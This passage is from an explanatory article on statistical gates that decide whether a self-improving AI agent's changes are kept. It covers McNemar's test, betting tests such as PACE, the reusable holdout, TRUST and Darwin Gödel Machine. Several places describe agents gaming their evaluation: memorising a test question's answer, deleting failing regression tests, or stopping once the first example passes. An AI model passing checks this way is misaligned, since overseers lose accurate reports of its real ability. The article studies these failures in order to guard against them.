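| Incumbent's pass rate | Gain must exceed | Share of failures to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 points | over 20% |
| 90% | 4.5 points | over 45% |
| 95% | 4.75 points | over 95% |
| 96% | 4.8 points | impossible, since only 4 points remain |

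The ceiling is a pass rate of 1/(1 + δ), or about 95.2% when δ = 0.05, and measurement error lowers it further. A smaller δ raises the ceiling but makes it harder for candidates to stay within the limit.

This ceiling comes from the rule's worst-case assumption. Suppose the incumbent passes 96% of tasks and a candidate fixes half the remaining failures without breaking anything. The candidate is two points better, but the Two-Gate rule rejects it because the rule's worst case is a 4.8-point loss on working tasks.

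Cai and colleagues propose a "Measured-margin" rule that subtracts the candidate's own measured losses instead. The company still sets a maximum loss, but a candidate that loses less needs a smaller gain. The rule could accept the candidate in this example if the measurements were precise enough.

Precise comparisons need more runs as the agent approaches a perfect score. Cai and colleagues allow partial credit, so an agent's score can approach 100% even if its rate of flagged failures stays the same. They prove that, in that case, halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the lower bound on the number of runs needed for the hardest comparisons. The method they show to be sufficient needs roughly four times as many runs per task.

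In another test, the gate accepted only two of 288 proposed changes to an agent that solves data-science problems, using 48 validation tasks for each group of candidates. In later tests on other tasks, about a third of the candidates appeared to gain at least 5 points on failed tasks while changing results on working tasks by no more than 50 points on average. Those estimates were noisy, and a limit of 50 points is too loose to guarantee an overall gain. But extra runs confirmed that one rejected candidate improved the overall score by at least 5.6 points. When the gate tested this candidate, it gained 14.6 points on failed tasks, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. An agent can therefore stop improving because the tests are too small, even while it still produces good changes.

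### Regression suites that only grow

Many teams add a regression test after every incident so that the same failure can't return unnoticed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to make such tests cheap and repeatable. The software records what the model and tools returned during a failed run. Engineers can then replay some of those responses while running the new code live. In tests on six recorded failures with simulated models, the replays failed when the code was faulty and passed when it was fixed or had only harmless changes.

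A full replay uses recorded responses instead of calling the model, so it costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. It works well for changes to the code around the model. If the company edits the prompt, however, the recorded responses still come from the old prompt. The company has to call the model again to test the new one, which costs more, and the results can vary between runs.

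If every test has to pass, a growing suite makes releases harder even when the agent hasn't changed. An agent that passes each test 99% of the time has a 13% chance of passing all of 200 tests and a 2% chance of passing all of 400. Old tests can also become wrong. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an agent that follows the new policy will fail a test that requires a refund on day 20.

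The mix of tests also changes over time. A suite made from past incidents contains many unusual requests, and several tests may cover the same fault. Its average score is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent serves ordinary customers, so the company should measure that on a separate sample of current requests.

Deleting every test that has passed for a year would be a mistake, since an agent may pass some of them only because of a prompt line that someone later removes. The company can correct tests when a policy changes, merge duplicates and run the least informative ones less often. *CASPER* proposes choosing which slices to run first based on what has changed. This finds likely failures sooner, but the 211 rules that damaged protected behaviour are a reason to run the other slices too before a release. A self-improving agent shouldn't be able to remove tests, because it could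 pass by deleting the ones it fails.

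## Testing whether one change is a real improvement

The greedy gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on automated research for search systems, calls this "keep-if-better" rule common. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" loop also uses it, according to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026). The rule is simple and takes little compute, but it accepts many changes that have no effect.

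*Masked Erosion* gives the greedy gate's chance of accepting a change that makes no difference as (1 − π)/2, where π is the chance of a tie. If both versions pass each of the 200 customer-service tasks 90% of the time, π is about 7%, so the gate accepts the change about 47% of the time. Against the same incumbent, it accepts a worse candidate with a true pass rate of 88% about 24% of the time, and rejects a better one with a true pass rate of 92% about 27% of the time.

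How quickly useless changes accumulate depends on whether the company retests the incumbent for each comparison. If it does, the gate accepts about 12 out of 25. If it keeps the incumbent's old score, each lucky acceptance raises the score the next proposal must beat. The first useless proposal has to beat the score of one equally good version, and the second has to beat the better of two such scores, so the chances of acceptance are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) adds these up to an average of 2.9 acceptances in 25 proposals and 6.5 in 1,000. However, the old score then overstates the incumbent's real performance, which makes it harder for a real improvement to pass.

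*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that run long series of experiments, adds a safety band to the greedy rule. The system estimates σ, the standard deviation of the score when the same code runs repeatedly. It accepts a candidate immediately if the gain exceeds 2σ and reruns it if the gain is smaller. But if the rerun only has to beat the incumbent's recorded score, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent still passes a little over a third of the time. This is mostly because the incumbent's run has a one-in-three chance of scoring lower than both of the candidate's runs.

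### Comparing the versions task by task

A better test compares the two versions' results task by task. The company runs both versions on the same tasks and counts a win where only the candidate passes and a loss where only the incumbent passes. It discards ties, where both pass or both fail, because they don't favour either version.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each remaining task is at best a fair coin flip between a win and a loss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well as the candidate. For w wins and l losses,

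p = probability of at least w heads in w + l fair flips

The new prompt passed 12 tasks that the old prompt failed and failed 8 that the old prompt passed, which raised the total from 180 passes to 184. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because 20 fair coin flips give 12 or more heads 25% of the time. The company accepts a new prompt if this probability, p, is below 5%. The table shows other possible results for a new prompt tested against the same old one.

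| Wins | Losses | Candidate's passes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 184 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 184 | 14.5% |
| 12 | 8 | 184 | 25.2% |
| 20 | 16 | 184 | 30.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 185 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 188 | 0.4% |
| 15 | 5 | 190 | 2.1% |

The first four candidates have the same score, but the evidence for them gets weaker as more tasks flip in both directions.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard task is hard for both versions. With 12 wins and 8 losses on 200 shared tasks, the 2-point gain has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 if each version had been tested on its own 200 tasks. Miller recommends analysing differences question by question for this reason. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at about 4 points with pairing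 alone and 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging.

*DRBENCHER* (2026) tested how well agents look up facts and calculate with them. It took the majority verdict of three runs on each question, then applied McNemar's test. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1% of the 268 questions right and Gemini Flash got 18.4%. The p-value was 0.243, so the gap could easily be luck, but a greedy gate, which accepts any higher score, would have switched from Gemini to Claude.

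*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the test to decide whether to accept an agent's edits to its own skill document, a file of instructions for a job. The test can count each loss as heavily as two wins. An edit must then win significantly more than two thirds of the tasks whose result changes, so even an edit with no losses needs eight wins instead of five. A separate rule limits the share of previously passing tasks that an edit may break.

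Across five benchmarks and four models, SAGE broke a smaller share of working tasks than the greedy gate in 19 of 20 combinations and reached a higher final score in all 20. On LiveMath, a mathematics test, the score rose from 34.15% to 48.78%. But those percentages match 14 and 20 right answers out of 41, so the test may have been small.

### A test that can stop at any time

McNemar's test assumes that the company fixes the number of tasks in advance. If the company instead checks the p-value after every win or loss and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, a useless candidate has about a 10% chance of being accepted within the first 20 wins and losses, and that chance keeps rising as the test goes on. But running all 200 tasks is wasteful if the answer is clear after 50.

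*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a June paper by an independent researcher, avoids this problem with a betting test. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on the candidate winning each task. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss by 0.5, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The test accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

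Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so eight are enough. With one loss, nine wins fall just short at 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or 19.2, so the candidate needs ten. The next table compares the two tests.

| Losses | Wins needed in McNemar's test | Wins needed in the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 8 | 18 | 22 |

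The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of accepting a useless candidate at or below 5%. If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet multiplies the wealth on average by at most

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

So the average wealth can't rise above its starting value of 1, whatever the stopping rule. Useless candidates can therefore reach 20 at most 5% of the time. If they reached it more often and betting stopped there, the average wealth would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1.

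Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains it through a gambler who starts with one unit and has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital. The reason for stopping doesn't matter, and *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) gives an order from the boss as one example. The company could even write more tasks after an inconclusive result and keep betting with its remaining wealth.

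This flexibility makes the test stricter than necessary when the company knows the maximum length. With at most 20 wins and losses, a useless candidate reaches a wealth of 20 only 2.1% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that testers who commit to a maximum length can use a lower threshold. Here, the company could accept at a wealth of 12 and still keep false acceptances to 4.8%.

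### What the 5% limit leaves out

The limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept five of them on average. It also holds only if each win or loss is independent of the others, which isn't the case when many of the tasks are rewordings of one another.

The limit also doesn't show how often a real improvement will pass. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses. That is a gain of 4 percentage points on 200 tasks and 20 on 40 tasks. If the incumbent fails only seven of the 200 tasks, no candidate can pass, because it can win on those seven at most.

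McNemar's test also misses many real improvements. Suppose a candidate wins 6% of tasks and loses 4% in the long run, making it 2 points better. On 200 tasks, the test would accept it about 17% of the time. Accepting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,600 tasks, which would cost $3,200 to run on both versions at a dollar a trial. If the candidate won 2% of tasks and lost none, about 340 tasks would be enough. Making the agent or the grader more consistent can therefore greatly reduce the number of tasks needed.

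### PACE's experiments

ZayxShawn tested the gates on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round. The gates accepted or rejected each edit based on results from the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn then checked the edits on 120 others. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on those 120 problems didn't rise, and as harmful if it fell.

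In the first setting, the prompt contained an instruction designed to hurt performance, so removing it gave a large, real gain. The table shows averages over five runs for each of the two larger models. The smallest model could not solve the problems even without the bad instruction.

| Model | Gate | Changes accepted per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
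| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted the one real improvement and nothing else. It also used about 18% fewer tests than the greedy gate, because it could stop early. Its 20-point advantage on the larger model may be luck, since the greedy gate's results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE). Five correct acceptances per model are too few to show that false acceptances are rare, since the true share could be as high as 45% by the formula for clean safety trials.

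A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE here, so the benefit came mostly from requiring strong paired evidence rather than from the betting. A gain of 57 points is also easy to detect, and betting should matter more for smaller gains, where the company can't tell beforehand how many tasks it will need.

The second setting had no planted improvement, and the agent ran at a temperature of 0.7, so its scores varied between runs. Over three runs per model, the greedy gate accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. PACE accepted fewer than one per run. If the incumbent kept its old score, even 1,000 useless proposals would lead to only 6.5 acceptances on average. The greedy gate accepted far more, which suggests that it retested the incumbent each round.

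Most of these needless changes did little damage. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The mid-sized model lost 3.1 points, but with a standard deviation of 7 points between runs. The largest lost no accuracy, although every change it accepted was false. ZayxShawn found similar patterns on SVAMP, another arithmetic test, and on multiple-choice science questions.

The experiments were narrow. One person designed the gate and the tests, all the models were small and from one family, and the agents could edit only their prompts. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the case for using the gate on more complex agents rests on argument, not experiments.

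### The price of caution

ZayxShawn repeated the first experiment with a milder bad instruction. Removing it added about 18 points. The greedy gate gained the full 18 points and PACE gained 14, but 17% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were harmful. An 18-point gain on 40 problems averages about seven more wins than losses, one short of the eight that PACE requires, so PACE could accept the change only when the result was better than average.

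*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared the two gates on newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents could edit their memory and workflow as well as their prompts. Each combination of model and benchmark had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 tasks for validation and 300 for the final test.

| Result across six combinations | Greedy | PACE |
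|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that were not improvements | 35–65% | 0–7% |
| Improving candidates that the gate accepted | 38–60% | 4–16% |
| Average final gain | 23.6 points | 22.4 points |
| Average largest drop during a run | 3.4–8.5 points | 0–0.1 points |

The greedy gate finished ahead in four of the six combinations. It accepted many useless changes but also far more of the good ones, which roughly made up for the useless ones. PACE's advantage was stability, which matters a great deal if customers use every accepted version, but much less if the company runs the process in a laboratory and releases only the final agent. Gao and colleagues were promoting a third gate of their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour either gate.

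Hu and Tang found a larger loss in performance when the test set was tiny. They wrote down their plan before having Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions into categories. With 16 tasks per decision, a gate based on McNemar's test accepted only two changes in eight runs of the smaller model and one in eight runs of the larger. None of the three changes was harmful, but the smaller model finished 7.4 points lower than it did with the greedy gate, and the larger model finished 12.3 points lower. With 64 tasks, the gaps narrowed to about 4 and 6 points.

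PACE was not part of those planned runs, but it needs even more wins than McNemar's test. The study also casts some doubt on the damage that greedy acceptance does. In early trials, Hu and Tang saw the kind of decline that ZayxShawn had reported when no real improvement was available, but the decline did not recur in the planned runs.

The right amount of caution depends partly on how good the proposals usually are, which neither McNemar's test nor the betting test takes into account. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement error follows one with standard deviation e. For a single candidate on fresh tasks, Hu and Tang show that the company gets the largest expected improvement by accepting any measured gain above

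−μe²/s²

The greedy gate's threshold of zero is ideal only if the average proposal makes no difference. If the company's prompt edits make the agent 2 points worse on average, with s = 3 and e = 2.2 points, the ideal threshold is about 1.1 points. The company should then accept the new prompt, which gained 2 points, although passing McNemar's test with 20 flipped tasks would require a gain of 5 points. If the edits vary less, with s = 1, the ideal threshold rises to 9.7 points, and the company should reject some changes that pass McNemar's test.

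To use this formula, the company needs records of how past edits turned out on a large set of other tasks. Poor estimates of μ and s could make the gate worse than a simple one. Hu and Tang built a gate on the same reasoning, using estimates from pilot runs. With 16 tasks per decision, its agents finished an average of 2.1 points below those with the greedy gate. That difference could be chance, but there was no sign of the improvement expected from the formula.

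## Testing many changes on the same tasks

McNemar's test and the betting test each evaluate a single change, ideally on tasks that nobody has used before. A company that tries 100 prompt edits a year would have to write 20,000 tasks to give every edit a fresh set of 200, so in practice it reuses the same 200. Mistakes would add up over the year even with fresh tasks, but reusing tasks also causes the agent to become fitted to those particular 200.

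### How sound decisions add up to many mistakes

Suppose 90 of the 100 edits make no difference and the other 10 each make the agent 2 points better. A test that accepts 5% of useless edits will accept an average of 4.5 of the 90. McNemar's test on 200 tasks accepts a 2-point improvement only about 17% of the time, so it will accept an average of about 1.7 of the 10 good edits. Nearly three quarters of the accepted edits are useless, and the chance of accepting at least one useless edit is 99%, because the 5% limit applies to each edit separately.

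### How a reused suite stops measuring the agent

The highest of many scores tends to overstate the true pass rate because it is partly due to luck. The same problem arises when a company bases a pass-rate floor on its best past result. If 100 versions of the agent each have a true pass rate of 90%, the highest score among them will average about 95%, even if nobody has read any of the tasks.

Scores can also reveal a test's hidden answers. Suppose a test has 200 yes-or-no questions. Someone submits 100 random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. The vote will get about 65% of the questions right, and with 500 sheets it will get about 80%. On new questions it would still get 50%. In 2015, Blum and Hardt described this kind of attack on machine-learning competitions.

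A self-improving agent usually learns much more than its score, because it reads its failures. Gao and colleagues tested how much harm this can do. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and graded both the answers and the sentences the agent cited as support. The agent used the same 20 questions to come up with changes and to test them, and a greedy gate decided which changes to keep. Over five runs, its average score on those questions rose by as much as 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent scored 2.2 points lower than when it started.

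One of the accepted changes shows how this happens. The agent had failed a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, so it stored the question in its memory with the correct answer and the location of the evidence. It then got full marks on that question, and the gate accepted the change. But the agent also retrieved this memory for other questions containing the word "album", which led it to read fewer paragraphs. On a question about a Korean boy group's debut album, it no longer saw a paragraph it needed. The agent's score fell on 13 of the 100 test questions and rose on none, and its average score dropped from 54.6% to 48.0%.

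### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, in *The Ladder* (2015), was to give competitors less information. The leaderboard shows the best score so far and changes only when a new entry beats that score by more than a fixed step. It then shows the new score rounded to a multiple of the step.

With a 3-point step and a displayed score of 90%, a candidate that scores 92% leaves the display unchanged, and one that scores 94% moves it to 93%. The display can rise only three times before it reaches 99%, so most of the 100 candidates don't change it. The random-sheet attack then fails because nobody can tell which sheets were lucky. Another version of the Ladder replaces the fixed step with a requirement that the gain exceed its standard error. The customer-service prompt that won 12 tasks and lost 8 gained 2 points with a standard error of 2.2, so it would not change the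 displayed score.

Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score is at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of entries and n the number of test examples. The number of entries hardly matters. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 on a 200-task suite raises the limit by only about 14%. But the limit itself is very loose on small suites. Leaving out the constant, it is about 37 points for 100 entries on 200 tasks and still about 5 points on 100,000 tasks. A company can sensibly use the Ladder to slow overfitting, but the proof gives it no useful assurance about a suite of a few hundred tasks. It also gets little protection if its developers or its agent can read the individual failures.

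*The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that lets developers see one set of tasks freely and keeps a second set hidden. For each candidate, software compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it reports only the score on the visible set, so the developers learn almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold. The software can report hidden scores only a fixed number of times, after which the company needs new hidden tasks.

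Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A candidate that scores 94% on the visible tasks and 93% on the hidden ones is reported as 94%. One that scores 97% and 89% is reported as roughly 89%, which shows the developers that they have overfitted. The noise limits how much any single hidden task can influence the reports, so the company can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

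This method also needs large suites. For a 90% agent, the scores on two random sets of 200 tasks typically differ by about 3 points even without overfitting. A 4-point threshold would use up much of the budget on chance differences, while a 10-point threshold would miss most of the overfitting a company cares about.

### Limiting the chance of any false acceptance

Neither method limits how many bad changes a company accepts over a long run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate that limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for AI systems, so the gate uses statistical evidence instead.

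The gate works by dividing a total error allowance, δ, among the tests. Before each test, the system fixes the candidate and reserves part of the allowance. It then collects new evidence and accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that part. It doesn't get the allowance back if the candidate fails. One possible division gives test number k

δ/(k(k + 1))

These amounts add up to at most δ, however long the run lasts. The next table applies this to a δ of 5% and a betting test that, like PACE, stakes half its wealth on each task.

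| Test | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Wealth needed | Wins needed with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

PACE, which allows 5% for every candidate, always needs eight wins. If the incumbent fails 20 of the 200 tasks, the gate would reject even a candidate that fixed every failure and broke nothing from the 13th test on. This is partly because the gate uses a betting test. McNemar's test would still accept 12 wins with no losses at that point. A company that knows it will run exactly 100 tests could also allow 0.05% for each, which would require 19 wins every time.

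The guarantee depends on valid evidence for each test. If the company has a large pool of tasks, it can draw a new random sample after the candidate is final. Wu and colleagues show that such a sample is valid evidence about the pool even when some tasks have appeared before. The sample is not evidence about tasks outside the pool, where the agent may do worse because it has become fitted to the pool as a whole.

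In one experiment with the Statistical Gödel Machine, a program repeatedly changed how finely it divided an interval when calculating integrals. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, a gate that relied on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and reached an average final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the eight-task gate, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed each test a 5% error rate also made no false acceptances, and it reached the same success rate with slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the eight-task gate made no mistakes.

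Simulations with noisier results showed a clearer difference in errors. The Statistical Gödel Machine made a false acceptance in 0.15–0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the gate with 5% per test. But it finished with lower performance in all four settings and cost more. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect. The looser gate accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000, so the stricter guarantee blocked real improvements while preventing almost no damage.

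The test missed improvements because smaller allowances made it less likely to accept real gains. For one modest gain, it had a 29% chance of accepting the candidate at a 5% allowance but only a 5% chance at the tenth test's allowance. At that smaller allowance, no test using the same 512 observations could have had more than a 15% chance. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of acceptances is finite even in an endless run. To keep improving, the company would have to keep making its tests larger.

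They also ran the gate on a model that classifies images. It accepted a version trained further at a lower learning rate, which won 3,941 of 25,000 comparisons and lost 954. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images but won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the rejected model was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. These results show that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

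### Limiting the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues' gate, TRUST, uses a looser standard. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by at least a stated margin. In their main experiments, the margin was 10 points and the limit was 30%. One bad change among 20 accepted would break a rule against any false acceptance, but it would be only 5% of the total.

**The error budget.** TRUST starts with a budget of 0.30. In a run of 30 rounds, it plans by default to spend an equal 0.01 in each. The allowed chance of accepting a bad candidate in a round is

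amount spent × (changes accepted so far + 1)

The allowed chance of wrongly accepting a bad change is therefore 1% before any acceptances, 2% after one and 5% after four, up to a preset maximum. The gate gets more lenient as it accepts more changes because each further mistake is a smaller share of the total. If the gate has accepted four changes and then accepts a bad one, that mistake adds at most one fifth to the final share of bad changes. A 5% chance of adding one fifth is an expected 1%, which is the amount allotted to that round. The allotments add up to at most 0.30, so the expected share of bad changes is also at most 0.30.

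A language model can shift spending towards promising candidates by reading the proposed change and the history of the run, then raising or lowering the amount for that round. The limit still holds if the model judges badly, because TRUST fixes the amount before it uses the test results. In one run, a candidate told the agent to split up complicated questions but kept an instruction to use only the first title on the page. The language model recommended strict treatment, and TRUST rejected the change. A version of TRUST with equal spending accepted it. Over five runs, the final score was 44.9% with the language model and 43.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

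**The loss margin.** TRUST uses a betting test, but it bets against the claim that the candidate is at least 10 points worse. A tie is evidence against this claim, since a candidate that much worse would lose more often. With half the wealth at stake, a win multiplies the total by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. The experiments averaged four such bets with different stakes.

The margin makes acceptance much easier. With 40 tasks and a 1% allowance, a candidate with no losses needs five wins in the first round, whereas it would need 11 if the margin were zero.

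Each round draws 40 tasks at random from a pool of 200. After ten rounds, the agent has encountered 89% of the pool on average, and its latest changes may suit those tasks. TRUST therefore applies a reuse correction, which requires stronger results as the chance of drawing a used task rises. At the strength Gao and colleagues chose, the correction eventually has the same effect as shrinking the 10-point margin to 8 points.

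The guarantee depends on this correction being large enough. On average, a candidate that is really 10 points worse must still score at least 8 points worse on tasks from earlier rounds. The Lady Gaga memory appeared to improve the agent on reused questions but made it 6.6 points worse on new ones, so overfitting can exceed a 2-point correction. That experiment reused only 20 questions, a harsher test than drawing from 200. Still, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to find the right correction from data.

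### How the gates compared

Gao and colleagues' comparison of the greedy gate with PACE also included TRUST and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) that use different formulas for the uncertainty in a score. They ran each gate five times, for 30 rounds per run, with each of the two models on HotpotQA, the reading test DROP, and the programming problem set APPS. SGM-B accepted no changes in any run. The table shows the average final gain, in points, for the other gates.

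| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | SGM-H | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 26.5 |
| Average | 23.6 | 22.4 | 2.8 | 24.8 |

TRUST had the largest gain in four of the six combinations, and the greedy gate did in the other two. The greedy gate's lead on DROP with DeepSeek was almost 5 points. TRUST's overall lead of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so it may be due to chance.

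The gates differed far more in the changes they accepted.

| Average across the six combinations | Greedy | PACE | SGM-H | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that were not improvements | 45.59% | 1.1% | 0% | 2.78% |
| Improving candidates that the gate accepted | 51% | 8% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Largest drop during a run, in points | 4.96 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

In one case, the greedy gate wrongly accepted an instruction telling the programming agent to finish once its program passed the first example in the problem. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5% on 40 validation problems but fell from 75.1% to 67.0% on the 300 test problems. In a problem about the number of days off in a year on Mars, the program written under the new instruction ignored days left over after the last full week. The first example had no leftover days, so it didn't expose the mistake.

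The 2.78% figure for TRUST is much better than its guarantee. The figure counts every accepted change that failed to raise the test score, while the guarantee covers only losses of at least 10 points and allows them to make up 30% of accepted changes. A 10-point loss would cost the customer-service company $5 per request. The guarantee is too weak to rely on for a live system because it allows so many losses of this size and doesn't limit 9-point losses at all.

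TRUST's good results also depend on its settings. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, the standard settings produced a final gain of 11.6 points, and 10% of the accepted changes were not improvements. A margin of zero led to no acceptances, and a 5-point margin cut the gain to 4.9 points. A 15-point margin produced the same 11.6-point gain, but 58% of the accepted changes were not improvements. Removing the reuse correction from the standard settings raised that share from 10% to 23%, while making the correction five times as strong cut the gain to 2.8 points. Gao and colleagues' standard settings were at or near the best of those they tried, but a company might not choose as well for its own tasks.

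The two Statistical Gödel Machine gates accepted only three changes between them in 60 runs, even though Gao and colleagues allowed each a 50% chance of a false acceptance per run. But this comparison is weak evidence about limiting the chance of any mistake, because SGM-H uses a formula that assumes the results could vary as much as possible. Under Wu and colleagues' version of that formula, a candidate tested on 40 tasks would need a 32-point gain in the first round and a 52-point gain in the last. A test that accounted for ties, like the ones Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, would have accepted smaller gains.

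The starting agents also had deliberate flaws, such as the instruction to use only the first title. Fixing these produced large gains that even a strict gate could detect. A company whose agent already works well will mostly see small gains, which would be harder to confirm with TRUST and PACE.

### When the agent can grow without limit

The Lady Gaga memory is an example of a more general problem. If an agent can store every test question with its answer, it can score 100% without getting better at new questions. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) that higher validation scores can't guarantee real improvement if a system is free to keep growing in this way.

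The proof uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a model family is. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A family with a VC dimension of 200 can fit some set of 200 examples whatever the right answers are, so a perfect score on those examples gives the company no evidence that the model will do well on new ones.

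Wang and colleagues consider all the models that a self-improving system could reach by changing itself. They show that the system can reliably learn from a limited number of examples, whatever the data look like, only if this whole collection of models has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the complexity of each model isn't enough, because a large collection of simple models can together fit almost anything.

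For example, a system might fit a curve to data and add a term to the equation whenever this improves its score. Each addition looks justified, but without a limit on the number of terms, the system can eventually fit any data, including noise. An agent that keeps adding memories, tools and code templates to pass a visible set of tests has the same problem.

Their proposed gate shares the name "Two-Gate" with Cai and colleagues' rule but works differently. It sets a cap, K, on the flexibility of everything the system can reach, and it requires a validation gain of more than twice the possible measurement error. With n validation examples and a permitted failure probability of δ, that error is roughly

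√((K + log(1/δ))/n)

The company can reuse the same examples for any number of changes if it fixes the cap and the required gain before seeing any validation results. The formula covers every model the system could reach, so it doesn't matter which ones the system tries. If the company adjusts the cap or the required gain in response to the results, it needs new examples or a reusable holdout.

The number of examples required is again the obstacle. If we leave out a constant and set K to 10 and δ to 5%, the error on 200 examples is 25 points, so a candidate would need to gain more than 50 points. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 130,000 examples. A language model is also far more flexible than a K of 10 allows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often do much better on new data than such worst-case formulas predict.

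The theory is more useful as a reason to limit what an agent can accumulate. A company can cap the length of the prompt and the number of stored memories, and forbid the agent from storing test questions. These limits don't provide the mathematical guarantee, but they make it harder for the agent to pass by memorising. The agent must not be able to raise the limits, since a longer memory would often improve its score.

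### Keeping weaker versions as starting points

Every gate described so far keeps one incumbent and discards the candidates it rejects. This can prevent the agent from improving further. Suppose an engineer reorganises the customer-service prompt so that each kind of request has its own page of instructions. The new version scores 2 points lower at first but would be much easier to improve. A gate that compares scores will reject it before anyone can make those improvements.

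*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps such versions in an archive. The system starts with one programming agent and creates a new one in each round. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few successors, but every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent studies the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent and archives it if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

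Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, while the underlying language models stayed the same. Choosing the highest score out of 80 agents exaggerates the gain somewhat. On 200 tasks, the highest-scoring of 80 equally good agents with a true rate of 50% would score about 8 or 9 points too high, far less than the 30-point rise on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues also report that the new features helped with other models and benchmarks.

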